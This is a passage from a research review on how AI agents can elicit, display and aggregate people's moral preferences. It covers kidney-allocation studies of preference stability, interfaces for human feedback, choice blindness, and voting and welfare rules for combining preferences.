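| Has weights that vary from one question to the next | Better only if the variation is small |

Active learning can do worse than random questions because it uses earlier answers to choose later questions. If the person has since changed their mind, the old answers lead the agent to ask about the wrong things. Random questions waste some of the person's time but don't have this weakness. Keswani and colleagues conclude that active learning is still useful when preferences are fairly stable and the model is roughly right. They tested no real people, so the study doesn't show how often these conditions hold.

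### When people cannot decide

Chaput's agent always requires a choice of action, and most active learning requires the person to pick one of two options. Flanigan and Si argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) that people sometimes have no answer to give. Someone may want to save as many lives as possible and also to protect their family. If a runaway trolley will kill either their mother or 1,000 strangers, they may have no settled way of weighing these priorities. If the agent then forces them to choose, it records a firm preference they don't have.

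Flanigan and Si simulated people who chose between candidates with five features. When torn or indifferent, they flipped a coin, followed the feature they cared about most or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The agent's estimates of how much weight they gave each feature were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. On average, its decisions lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the utility at stake, but in the worst case they lost 17% to 39%, and even a few bad decisions can matter a great deal if each one concerns a patient.

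The agent learned much faster when people could say they were undecided. At a moderate level of indecision, it came close to the true weights after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 when people were forced to choose and 0.34 when it discarded the undecided answers. Indecision is informative because it often means that the considerations on each side nearly balance. Letting people also say whether they were torn or indifferent made almost no difference.

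These simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise. Real people might say they are undecided just to avoid thinking. The agent may also have to act before they make up their minds. Chaput suggests that when a dilemma arises at three in the morning, the agent should take a default action and save the dilemma for the user to settle later. The same approach would help when people are still undecided.

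Some priorities may not show up in comparisons. For example, a person may want a rule that does not place most of the harm on one group, and whether a single decision fits that aim depends on all the other decisions. Flanigan and Si prove that separate comparisons cannot reveal the strongest priorities of this kind, however many questions the agent asks. Chaput's method has a similar limitation. A user who would accept a cold evening once a week, but not every day, cannot express this unless one of the eleven numbers records past cold evenings.

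### Games and moral theories

People may not know their own moral preferences well enough to report them in a questionnaire. For this reason Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Serious Games for Ethical Preference Elicitation*, built a serious game, meaning a game with a purpose beyond entertainment. The player flies a drone that puts out fires in a city and faces three kinds of dilemma:

- Two buildings are on fire, one with many people inside and one with few. The game uses this choice to measure utilitarianism.
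- People need rescuing from a building that could destroy the drone, such as a fireworks store. This choice measures the virtue of bravery.
- There is a fire in a restricted area, such as an airport. This choice measures respect for rules and duties.

At the end, the game shows players how closely their choices match each moral theory. Deshmukh and colleagues had not yet validated the game with real users when they presented it. The choices are also hard to interpret, because a player who risks the drone at the fireworks store may be brave or may have calculated that lives are worth more than a drone.

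In *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users' Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, Seakgwa (2024), at the University of Cape Town, built three prototypes for identifying a user's moral theory and tested them on people. They were meant for Genet, a design that lets users choose the moral theory their agent will follow. Since few users know the philosophical terms, the prototypes work out the theory from a user's answers. One used psychological questionnaires, another used scenarios about values, and the third used thought experiments.

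Twenty participants found all three prototypes acceptably easy to use, but the prototypes were equally inaccurate at identifying people's moral theories. Even established questionnaires did not predict the moral judgements of at least some participants. The sample was small, but the result is a reason to doubt that assigning each user one moral theory is a good basis for an agent's decisions. It is stronger evidence against the Southampton game's way of scoring players than against using games at all, because an agent could learn from players' choices without assigning them a theory.

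A game may also change the preferences it is supposed to measure. *Using a game-based learning approach to help students* (2025) reports, based on surveys, that first-year science students' ethical perspectives changed after they played the commander of a new space colony and reflected on the game. Such changes make it harder to tell whether a game has recorded a player's earlier views or produced new ones.

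### Conversations and language models

A conversation can bring out reasons that a choice between two options wouldn't reveal. In *An Anthropologist LLM to Elicit Users' Moral Preferences Through Role-Play*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) had ten people play a role-playing game about digital privacy. In one scene, a player who had found evidence of a scam refused to go to the police, and explained that the authorities had ignored an earlier report. Without that explanation, an agent might have concluded that the player didn't care about fraud.

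A researcher, not the language model, led the games and the group discussions afterwards. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, received the players' diaries and stories and the researcher's notes, and wrote a profile of each player. It then predicted their answers to ten new yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a bar to get a discount. De Ninno and colleagues found that the predictions were better when the model had this rich material and instructions to interpret it as an anthropologist would.

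This is only a pilot with ten players. The model was also not independent, because players could ask ChatGPT for advice during the game and the researchers used it to draft the test questions. The sessions took 84 to 126 minutes, which is a long time to spend on one topic.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, used a language model in the questioning and tested the method on many more people. The model first wrote reasons for choosing each option in a large set of moral dilemmas, then condensed these reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy, tradition and social harmony. Participants then made 20 choices. After each choice, some saw three statements about what it seemed to reveal about their preferences, and could keep or remove each one. Others could adjust each statement on a five-step scale.

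In the moral dilemma study of 450 people, the agent predicted people's other choices 8.1 percentage points better with the ten dimensions than with ten random combinations of features. Letting people keep or remove statements added another 4.5 points, and letting them adjust statements added 2.3. The feedback helped most when the agent had seen only a few choices, so asking people what a choice meant can partly replace asking for more choices.

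In a parallel study of 449 people choosing films, removing wrong statements from the summaries of their tastes did not improve the predictions. Participants still preferred the summaries that included this feedback. A user's approval of what an agent has learned is therefore weak evidence that the agent will predict that user's choices correctly.

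## How can preferences be shown so that people can compare and correct them?

While an agent is asking questions, it shows the user options to compare, such as two patients or two recorded drives. Once it has learned a preference model, it shows the model so that the user can find mistakes in it. A display that is good for one task may be useless for the other. For example, a user can easily choose between two drives on video without knowing what weights the agent inferred from the choice.

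### From sampling to feedback

Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, breaks the work of judging an AI system's outputs into five stages:

1. Data sampling: the system picks which outputs to show.
2. Visual transformation: it turns them into something a person can take in, such as a video, a chart or a shortened text.
3. Interactive display: it puts the result on a screen where the person can open the details.
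4. Analysis and interaction: the person explores and compares.
5. Feedback: the person's choice, ranking or rating becomes training data.

In a kidney study, sampling picks the two patients for a participant to compare, and visual transformation turns their medical records into a short table. If the table leaves out the patients' dependents, researchers can't learn from the participant's answers that he or she cares about dependents. Active learning can't fix this because it improves only the sampling stage.

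Changing the form of feedback can save a lot of work. The people who judged answers from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so one ranking of nine answers gives 36. These comparisons overlap heavily, and the developers had to process all the pairs from a ranking together to keep the reward model from overfitting. Shi argues that researchers too often treat such choices as implementation details.

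### Comparing groups of behaviours

Teaching a simulated robot to walk forward can take more than 700 pairwise comparisons. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface in which people compare whole groups of behaviours instead. The program sorts recordings of the robot by how similar the movements are, allowing for differences in speed, and draws them as a circular chart. Each segment of the innermost ring is one behaviour, and the segments further out are larger and larger groups. Grey lines across the middle mark suggested comparisons, and coloured lines mark those the user has already made.

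When the user clicks on two segments, the two groups of videos appear side by side. The user can remove a video that doesn't belong or move it to the other group, and then picks the better group. If the groups contain eight and five behaviours, the program records eight pairwise preferences, enough to use every behaviour at least once. It doesn't record all 40 possible pairs, because robots trained that way often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. The chart leaves out the scores that the agent predicts for each behaviour, because they might influence the user.

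The paper's two headline figures come from different tests. The first, a 69.34% higher return (the total reward that the trained agent collects), comes from a test with simulated users. The researchers trained agents on six standard tasks, five times per task with each method. The table gives the average final rewards.

| Task | Pairwise comparison | Interactive groupwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
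| Hopper: hop forward | 1,221 | 2,053 |
| HalfCheetah: run forward | 579 | 1,269 |
| Walker: run forward | 92 | 603 |
| Reacher: touch a target | −280 | −202 |
| MountainCar: drive to the finish line | 18,059 | 18,259 |
| GridWorld: move to a goal | 762 | 770 |

The gain ranged from about 1% in the last two tasks to more than sixfold for Walker. Kompatscher and colleagues put all the scores on a common scale before averaging them. The simulation favoured the new interface because its simulated user chose groups by their true average rewards, on the assumption that a person exploring the chart could see which behaviours were better. Much of the benefit may come from collecting more preferences. When the researchers gave both methods the same number of preferences, the interactive method still did better on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

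The second figure, 86.7% more preferences in the same time, comes from ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning. They spent 21 minutes with each interface on a single task, Hopper. The figure counts preferences rather than decisions, and one decision about two groups produces several preferences. The error rate was 10.8% with the new interface and 12.8% with pairwise comparison. Robots trained through the new interface scored 60.9% higher, but with only ten people this difference was not statistically significant. The experts found the new interface harder to use. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 200 behaviours at a time.

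Grouping is riskier when the choices are moral. Two drives may follow almost the same path at the same speed, while only one passes dangerously close to a cyclist. A program that groups drives by movement would put them together, and the user's verdict on the group would apply to both unless the user noticed the cyclist and moved one of the videos.

### Helping people notice what matters

People often miss such details even when they compare only two videos. In a preliminary study of 12 people for *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) found signs that people overlook less noticeable features of a robot's movements and settle on biased criteria. They built an interface that draws attention to these features and tested it with 42 people, who each judged 105 pairs of recordings of a robot picking up and placing objects. People using the new interface noticed more relevant details and labelled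 the pairs more consistently than people using a conventional one. But if the designer forgets to include cyclists among the features, users could become even less likely to notice them.

Long texts are also hard to compare. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for comparing two chatbot answers. A language model splits each answer into short claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, it splits a sentence saying that an actor has written and directed two short films into one claim about writing and another about directing. The interface fades claims that have little to do with the user's question and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. Users can still read the full texts.

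In a test with 160 people, each participant compared five pairs of answers with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side view. They picked the right answer 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a modest gain on a task where guessing would give 50%. The gain was also modest, at 6.4 percentage points, among the 138 people who were not always fully certain of their choices. Participants took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF.

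The answer counted as right was the one people had preferred in an existing dataset from the AI company Anthropic, so the test measured agreement with other people's judgements of which answer was more helpful. Shi and colleagues count it as an advantage that DxHF brings users closer to the consensus. For an agent trying to learn one person's moral views, this could be a fault, because the person may have good reasons to disagree. The software also affects which claims look important by fading others, and it might fade the claim that a particular user finds morally decisive. One participant warned that people who read only the claims could miss the overall impression of the text.

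### Showing what the agent has learned

The simplest way to show a preference model is to list its weights, but Chaput doubted that ordinary users can tell from weights how an agent will behave. Other researchers have tried curves, trees and examples of behaviour.

*Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth, 2016) presents a system for people who must balance several measures of a machine-learning program, such as accuracy and computing cost. Each question is a comparison card that shows two options in a back-to-back bar chart, with a pair of bars for every measure. The user answers that A is better, that B is better or that they are equal. The system never shows a pair in which one option is at least as good on every measure, because it already assumes the answer.

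From the answers it learns a separate utility for each measure and multiplies them:

U(x) = u₁(x₁) × u₂(x₂) × … × uₙ(xₙ)

Each of these utilities lies between 0 and 1, so an option that scores close to zero on one measure gets a low total even if it does well on the others. The system can plot each utility as a curve, with a band around it for uncertainty. One simulated user wanted the first measure as low as possible, provided that the second stayed above 0.6. The first curve sloped steadily downward and the second rose sharply around 0.6, so a real user could have quickly recognized the rule. Such plots would also suit the model by Cousins and colleagues, in which a patient's first dependent may count for much more than the second.

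A model can be displayed clearly and still misrepresent the user's preferences. Dewancker and colleagues used only simulated users to test how well the learned utilities ranked 10,000 options. A score of 1 meant the same order as the user's, and 0 meant no relation. After 20 questions, the model scored 0.86 for a user who gave one measure twice the weight of the other, but 0.69 for the user with the 0.6 limit. For a user with limits on two measures, it scored only 0.33, even after 30 questions. The paper describes no way to edit a curve directly, so a user who spotted a mistake would have to correct it by answering more questions.

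In *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models*, Allen, Moussa and Liu (2019) let users correct the model itself. Their program asks people to choose between cars and draws what it has learned as a lexicographic preference tree. The most important attribute is at the top, and lower ones matter only when two cars tie on everything above them. For example, a buyer might look first at body type, preferring minivans to sedans, and then compare minivans by price. If every branch has the same order of attributes and preferences, the tree shrinks to a list. The user can then say that price should come before the number of seats, or that a big luggage space is better than a medium one. The program treats these corrections as fixed requirements and relearns the rest of the model.

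People can read such a tree without knowing mathematics, but it cannot represent a trade-off. If a kidney program's tree put age group above dependents, it would always choose a patient from the younger group, even over an older patient with five children. Full trees also grow quickly as attributes are added. Allen and colleagues therefore display only the top few levels, and when their program learns many trees, it shows a few representative ones. The hidden levels matter less on average, but they decide every case in which two options tie higher up, and users cannot correct levels they don't see. Allen and colleagues had not yet tested their program on users.

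An agent can also show what a change in its weights would do. In *Interactive Reward Tuning*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe a system for adjusting the weights in a robot's reward function. One of its two views maps all the sampled behaviours, and the other plays the ones the user selects and graphs how they unfold over time. The user switches between the views to look for a promising direction in which to change the weights. In simulations, the system needed fewer queries than the methods it was compared with. It partly answers Chaput's worry, because users judge the behaviour itself instead of predicting it from numbers. But the weights may still be wrong even when the user is happy with the behaviour on the screen, as with the simulated drivers whose routes looked the same whether they cared about speed or fuel.

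### Why more than two or three values are hard to show

When there are two values, an agent can plot the options on the Pareto front as points on a chart, with one value on each axis. Chaput's compromise would be in the middle, between the two one-sided actions at the ends. The user can then see how much of one value they would give up to gain some of the other.

In *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning*, Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues (2023) ask users to compare two sets of options, called fronts, instead of two single options. Each front shows the trade-offs between accuracy and energy use that one version of a machine-learning program offers. One user might like a front with many evenly spaced compromises, while another wants the widest possible range. With 28 comparisons from simulated users, the system did about as well as an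 expert who knew the right mathematical measure of a good front, and usually much better than someone who picked the wrong one. Giovanelli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited in practice to two objectives, because people might find it hard to rate fronts with more.

A third value needs a third axis, and on a flat screen some points will hide others. The agent could instead draw a separate chart for each pair of values, but four values would take six charts and ten would take 45. Each chart can also mislead. Suppose one action scores [0.5, 0.5, 0.1] and another [0.4, 0.4, 0.9]. On a chart of the first two values, the second action looks worse, although it is far better on the third.

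Software can combine many values into a flat map that places similar options close together, but a point's position no longer shows how good the option is on any particular value. Bar charts avoid this problem because each added value gets its own bar. However, the user then has to weigh all the bars mentally, which the display was meant to make easier.

### Does the display change the answer?

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, written in 2022 and published in 2026) compared six ways of asking for an opinion. Each of the 360 participants used only one interface to guide a program that either summarized news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. Some rated a single result on a slider or chose between two results. Others rated several results, ranked them without ties, ranked them with ties, or placed them on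 a scale that recorded both their order and the distance between them. Every interface included an "I don't know" option.

The interface changed what people reported. In the text task, people who had to rank summaries without ties chose "I don't know" significantly more often than those who could declare a tie. Some of them were probably indifferent and had no other way to say so. An agent that took their answers literally would conclude they were undecided. People also reported more ties when ranking a list than when choosing between two results, though partly because a longer list contains more pairs that can tie.

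The interface also affected speed. People took longer to judge a list than a pair, but they didn't take longer per item. Those who rated one result at a time went through more rounds than those who chose between two. Ou and colleagues recommend the scale that records order and distance, and suggest choosing between two results when speed matters most. Nobody judged the same results with two different interfaces, so the study doesn't show that a display can reverse someone's preference.

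Most of the tests described here concern robots or text, and the rest concern photographs or the settings of machine-learning programs. There is less evidence on moral choices. The only person who used Chaput's charts of conflicting actions was their designer. Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct written statements about their moral preferences, which improved the agent's predictions, but they did not test charts. The designers of a food-rescue algorithm also showed stakeholders explanations of the models of their own preferences.

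Tests on moral choices would need a different measure of success. Kompatscher and colleagues could count the experts' errors because they had told the experts what the robot was supposed to do, but no researcher can tell a participant the correct weight to give a dependent. A study could instead show each participant the same dilemma in two displays, some days apart, and ask those whose answers changed which answer they stand by.

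## Are people's moral preferences stable enough to learn?

People sometimes change their answer to a moral dilemma when nothing relevant has changed, so if someone answers the same dilemma differently in two displays, the display may not be the reason. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people three times, 6 to 8 days apart, about the same cases of sacrificing some people to save others. Between 8% and 20% of participants switched sides. Most designers question each person only once, so they would miss such switches.

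### Ten sessions with the same patients

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies in which people recruited online chose between kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including the same six pairs of patients, three meant to be easy and three meant to divide people. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the attributes so that participants would be less likely to recognize a pair. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions. Cousins and colleagues later tested their two-stage model on data from these studies.

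For each repeated pair, Boerstler and colleagues counted how often participants departed from their own more common choice. This happened about 1% of the time or less in the easy cases and 12–14% of the time in the second study's three hard cases. In the first study, only one hard case really divided people, and the rate there was 10%. Someone who flipped a coin at each of 20 showings would depart from their more common choice about 41% of the time, so these participants were far from random. Consistency also varied a lot from person to person. Five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to a repeated pair, while a few split their answers to a pair almost evenly.

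Carelessness does not seem to explain the reversals. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 in one hard case. The number of differences between the patients mattered little, since the patients in one easy pair differed in five attributes, as did those in every hard pair.

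The best predictor of a reversal was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights with the Bradley–Terry model and found more reversals where the two patients' scores were nearly equal. This result is partly circular, because the answers to the repeated pairs helped determine the weights, and changing an answer to a pair pulls its two scores together. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, avoided this problem by estimating the weights from other pairs, and again found that close decisions were less stable. Its 404 participants completed three to five sessions and changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the case.

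### What reversals do to a preference model

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient across all possible pairs. For comparison, they simulated people who applied one fixed rule without mistakes.

| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same simulated rule-follower, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
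| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Even a perfectly consistent person would reach only about 88% agreement, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. Real people score seven to nine points lower. The table shows them agreeing with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, but it understates the difference because the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person learned from only one session each.

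Boerstler and colleagues take the shortfall as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. This evidence is weak, because the models fitted to a person's answers would also differ if that person had fixed weights but sometimes answered at random.

In the follow-up, Keswani and colleagues divided participants by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. Models trained on one person's answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable one. For the least stable group, predictions also tended to get worse as participants answered more questions after training. An agent that learned preferences this way would therefore serve users with unstable preferences much worse than others.

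People reverse their choices most often in hard cases, but those choices also reveal the most about their weights, so a designer can't solve the problem by leaving those cases out.

### Reasoning aloud

A record of choices doesn't show why somebody changed their mind. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. They first asked which facts about a patient should count, then presented three pairs of patients and asked for reasons. Two of the pairs came from the ten-session study, where many people had reversed their answers.

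Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether an attribute was relevant while explaining themselves. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not count. Faced with two actual patients, this person started using working hours as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Two others revised their views on dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

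Some participants had no clear strategy. One tried to give each patient points and got stuck when the totals seemed equal. Several wanted more information and said it might change their answer. Without it, they may guess differently each time. Two gave reasons that didn't seem consistent from one pair to the next, though the interviewers may not have heard enough to work out their strategy.

A weighted sum can represent some of what the participants did:

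| What a participant did | Can a weighted sum represent it? |
|---|---|
| Gave points for each advantage, with more for the important ones | Yes |
| Counted only whether a patient had any dependents | Only if the designer replaces the number with a yes or no |
| Counted dependents only if the patient was young | Only with an extra term for the combination |
| Looked at dependents only if the years of life gained were close | No |
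| Began to use an attribute after calling it irrelevant | Not with one fixed set of weights |
| Followed no clear strategy | No, it treats the variation as noise |

The two-stage model can handle the second and third rows, but the rule about close years of life is harder. Suppose patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, B would gain 16 and has one, and C would gain 12 and has two. If "close" means within five years, the rule ranks B above A and C above B, because the years are close and dependents decide. But it ranks A above C, because they are eight years apart and so years decide. No model that gives each patient a single score can reproduce this cycle, however flexible its curves are.

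Most participants nevertheless said that weighing attributes described their thinking well, although they could not give exact weights. Many of them may have been trying to apply a weighted sum. That would explain why the model predicts well, but it would still miss the moments when people reconsidered.

### Noise, construction or learning?

A person may change their answer to a moral question for at least three reasons. They may have a fixed preference but sometimes fail to express it. They may have had no preference until they were asked and had to form one. Or they may have thought about the matter and learned something.

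If reversals are noise, the designer should ask again and average. If a person gives their usual answer to a hard case 86% of the time and the lapses are independent, the majority of three answers will match the usual one about 95% of the time. Reversals are concentrated in close calls, as random utility models predict, which fits this reading. The pattern also fits people who are indifferent between two patients and pick either one. Their outlook is stable, and the designer should record a tie instead of looking for a favourite. Boerstler and colleagues add that the patients themselves are not indifferent, so an agent needs to know when its user is indifferent.

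The evidence that people form preferences while answering comes mainly from experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements on a paper form. The researchers then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements and asked participants to explain their ratings. Most participants (69%) missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. Even when people had chosen the very end of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals.

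Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with 50 people who compared chatbot answers, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. But the task didn't involve moral questions, and participants saw only the swapped answer when they explained their choice, so some may have had a real preference and forgotten which text it was for. Hall and colleagues also found that people with stronger opinions noticed swaps more often, so choice blindness doesn't show that all moral preferences are made up on the spot.

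If people form preferences while answering, averaging their answers won't help much. Wu points out that wording and context bias such answers in a particular direction, so repeating a question in the same form repeats the bias. A designer would need to vary the wording and the display, and could ask people to state their criteria before they choose.

Wu also tested the effect of concentrating false answers in close calls, using reward models, which are networks trained on human comparisons to score a chatbot's answers. Reversing the 30% of comparisons that were closest flipped 40% of the smaller model's preferences, while reversing the 30% that were clearest flipped only 23%. This is a worst case, because people waver over close calls instead of getting every one backwards. The result still suggests that an overall error rate is not very informative unless the designer knows where the errors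 are.

If people are learning, the designer should give their latest answers more weight, because an average would mix a considered view with the one it replaced. The person who came to see working hours as a sign of quality of life is a plausible example. In the follow-up study, about half of the participants came to rely more on their most important attribute as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues note that these people may have worked out what they cared about, or may have been tired and taken a shortcut. The designer should trust the later answers if people were learning and the earlier ones if they were tired, but their choices look the same in both cases.

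Some evidence could separate the readings:

- **Time.** Pure noise should cause as many reversals after an hour as after a week. In the follow-up study, models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, which counts against pure noise, but the correlation was only −0.12.
- **Direction.** Someone who has learned something should move to a new answer and stay there, while noise goes back and forth.
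- **Presentation.** If people form preferences while answering, a new order or wording should shift their answers in a predictable direction. The kidney studies shuffled the order to cancel out such effects and did not measure them.
- **Reasons.** A person who has learned something should be able to say what it was, and the reason should predict new choices. If working hours really stood for quality of life, they should stop mattering once the description states each patient's quality of life directly.

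Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why an individual changed, and they call for data on people's reasons. The reasons people give also need testing, because participants in the choice blindness experiments gave convincing reasons for choices they had never made.

The studies so far suggest that people's preferences about easy cases are stable enough to learn from a single session. For hard cases, the designer needs to repeat questions on different days, and some people will still have no settled preference. All the kidney studies used participants with no stake in the outcome and lasted about two weeks. Doctors and patients might have more stable preferences, and anyone's preferences might change more over several years.

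### Correcting judgments before using them

A designer could also try to remove the mistakes from people's answers. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) begins with a transplant surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. It proposes an AI that predicts what the surgeon would say if he were informed, clear-headed and unbiased. He would still make the decision, but if the prediction differed from his choice, he would have a reason to stop and think.

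Their method is a hybrid of the top-down and bottom-up approaches, with these steps:

1. Ask the public and medical staff which facts about patients should and should not count.
2. Edit the list to remove vagueness and repetition, and add considerations that ethicists have proposed.
3. Check the edited list with new participants.
4. Ask people to choose between patients when the listed features conflict, with the option of flipping a coin.
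5. Fit a model to each person's choices and test it on new cases.
6. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

The last step follows an idea of the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers would correct for ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and measuring how their judgments change. They would detect confusion by varying how many features each patient has. If a feature matters a lot to someone when there are nine features but not when there are three, the person may have been overwhelmed. They would reduce bias by hiding facts such as race. Because other facts, such as a postcode, can still reveal race, they would also compare how often otherwise similar black and white patients are chosen and adjust the model for any gap. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg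 proposed these corrections but had not tested all of them.

One objection is that whoever builds the system decides what counts as an error. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that they only apply people's own standards. Nearly everyone agrees that moral judgments shouldn't rest on ignorance, confusion or bias, and most people in their surveys said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. New information corrects a person's judgment only if that person also sees the information as relevant.

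This reply works well in simple cases. If a surgeon says that race must not count and the model shows that it does, removing its influence helps the surgeon. Leaving the answers alone would not be neutral, because the designer would be giving the surgeon's judgment at three in the morning as much weight as one made after a night's sleep.

The reply is less convincing when a person's standards are unclear or unusual. A feature that most people consider irrelevant may still be relevant by the standards of someone who disagrees. The participant who called working hours irrelevant and then used them could be biased or could have changed their mind, and the designer has to decide which. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion is hard to distinguish from reasonable sensitivity to context. One participant in the interviews gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise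 similar, and a program designed to detect confusion might remove that adjustment.

Interviewers must also choose which facts to give participants. The interviewers told their participants that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and some participants then treated waiting time as important only within that range. Different facts might have produced a different threshold.

The designer would have less power if the system showed people each correction to their answers, along with the original answer and the reason for the change, and let them refuse it. Both answers should stay on the screen, because people who see only the altered one may defend it as their own.

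## Which ways of combining preferences count as just?

Even an agent with a perfect model of everyone's preferences would need a rule for deciding what to do when people disagree. Each common rule reflects an idea of justice, and different rules can lead to different choices from the same preferences.

### Seven rules and one decision

Suppose an agent must choose X, Y or Z on behalf of Ann, Ben and Cleo, whose utilities are:

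| | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Y | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Majority rule compares the options two at a time and prefers the one that more people rank higher. Ann and Ben both put X first, so X beats each of the others by two votes to one. The rule is based on political equality, so everyone has one vote, and strong feelings don't make it count for more. The case for majority rule is very good when there are only two options, because the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that no other rule treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always lets a single changed vote break a tie.

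The Borda count uses the whole ballot, giving each option one point for every option ranked below it. X gets two points from Ann, two from Ben and none from Cleo, so it wins with four points to Y's three and Z's two. The rule favours options with broad support, so it may pass over a majority's favourite if everyone else ranks it last. It is also closely related to the way developers train reward models on many people's comparisons.

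The utilitarian sum adds up everyone's utilities. X wins again, with 20 against 18 and 15. A unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it, so the gains to Ann and Ben under X outweigh Cleo's bad result.

Maximin chooses the option that gives the worst-off person the most utility. The lowest utility is 1 under X, 4 under Y and 5 under Z, so maximin chooses Z. The rationale is that people should be able to justify an inequality even to the person who has least. But maximin ranks Z equal to a fourth option that gives Ann 5, Ben 7 and Cleo 6, although two people would gain from switching to it and nobody would lose. *Original position arguments* traces this objection to the economist Amartya Sen in 1970. Leximin avoids it by comparing the worst-off people first and, if they tie, the second worst-off, and so on. It ranks the fourth option above Z because the second-lowest utility is 6 instead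 of 5.

Nash welfare multiplies the utilities, which gives 90 for X, 192 for Y and 125 for Z. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, who used such a product to describe fair bargains. Under this rule, each person's gain or loss counts as a percentage. Moving from Y to X would raise Ann's utility by 25% and Ben's by 50%, but Cleo would lose 75% of hers, so the product would fall. Nash welfare therefore protects people who have little, without giving them the absolute priority that maximin does.

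Proportionality applies to a series of decisions or a budget that people can divide. It requires that a group with a third of the people control about a third of the outcome, so that minorities still have some influence. If the same choice came up three times, a proportional rule could choose X twice and Z once. Cleo would get a total of 7, compared with 3 if X won every time. But she would get 12 if the agent always chose Y, so a fair share of influence may still leave a minority worse off than a compromise would.

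The table gives each rule's scores, its choice, and its choice after doubling all of Cleo's utilities.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Choice | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (head-to-head wins) | 2 | 1 | 0 | X | X |
| Borda count | 4 | 3 | 2 | X | X |
| Utilitarian sum | 20 | 18 | 15 | X | Y |
| Nash welfare | 90 | 192 | 125 | Y | Y |
| Maximin and leximin (lowest utility) | 1 | 4 | 5 | Z | Y |

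### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Doubling Cleo's utilities changes neither her ranking nor the ratios between her numbers. She might have rated the options out of 20 while the others rated them out of 10. Yet the sums become 21, 22 and 20, and the lowest utilities become 2, 6 and 5, so the winner under both the sum and maximin changes to Y. That change is right if Cleo really cares twice as much, but if she only uses bigger numbers, it gives her influence she has no claim to. Her choices among the three options are the same in both cases, so they can't show which is true.

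The rules require different kinds of comparison between people's utilities. Majority rule and the Borda count require none. The sum needs a common unit, so that a point for Cleo is worth as much as a point for Ann, but each person's scale can start anywhere. Maximin needs common levels, because its result depends on whether Cleo at 4 is worse off than Ben at 6. Nash welfare needs no common unit, because doubling one person's utilities doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But it needs a meaningful zero for each person, because adding 3 to all of Cleo's utilities changes the products to 360, 336 and 200, and X wins.

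When an agent learns from pairwise comparisons, Bradley–Terry weights are larger for people who choose consistently. If it added up the utilities, it would give these people more influence than people who waver, even if they care equally. The comparisons also don't determine where zero is on each person's utility scale, so the result under maximin or Nash welfare would depend on where the designer set it.

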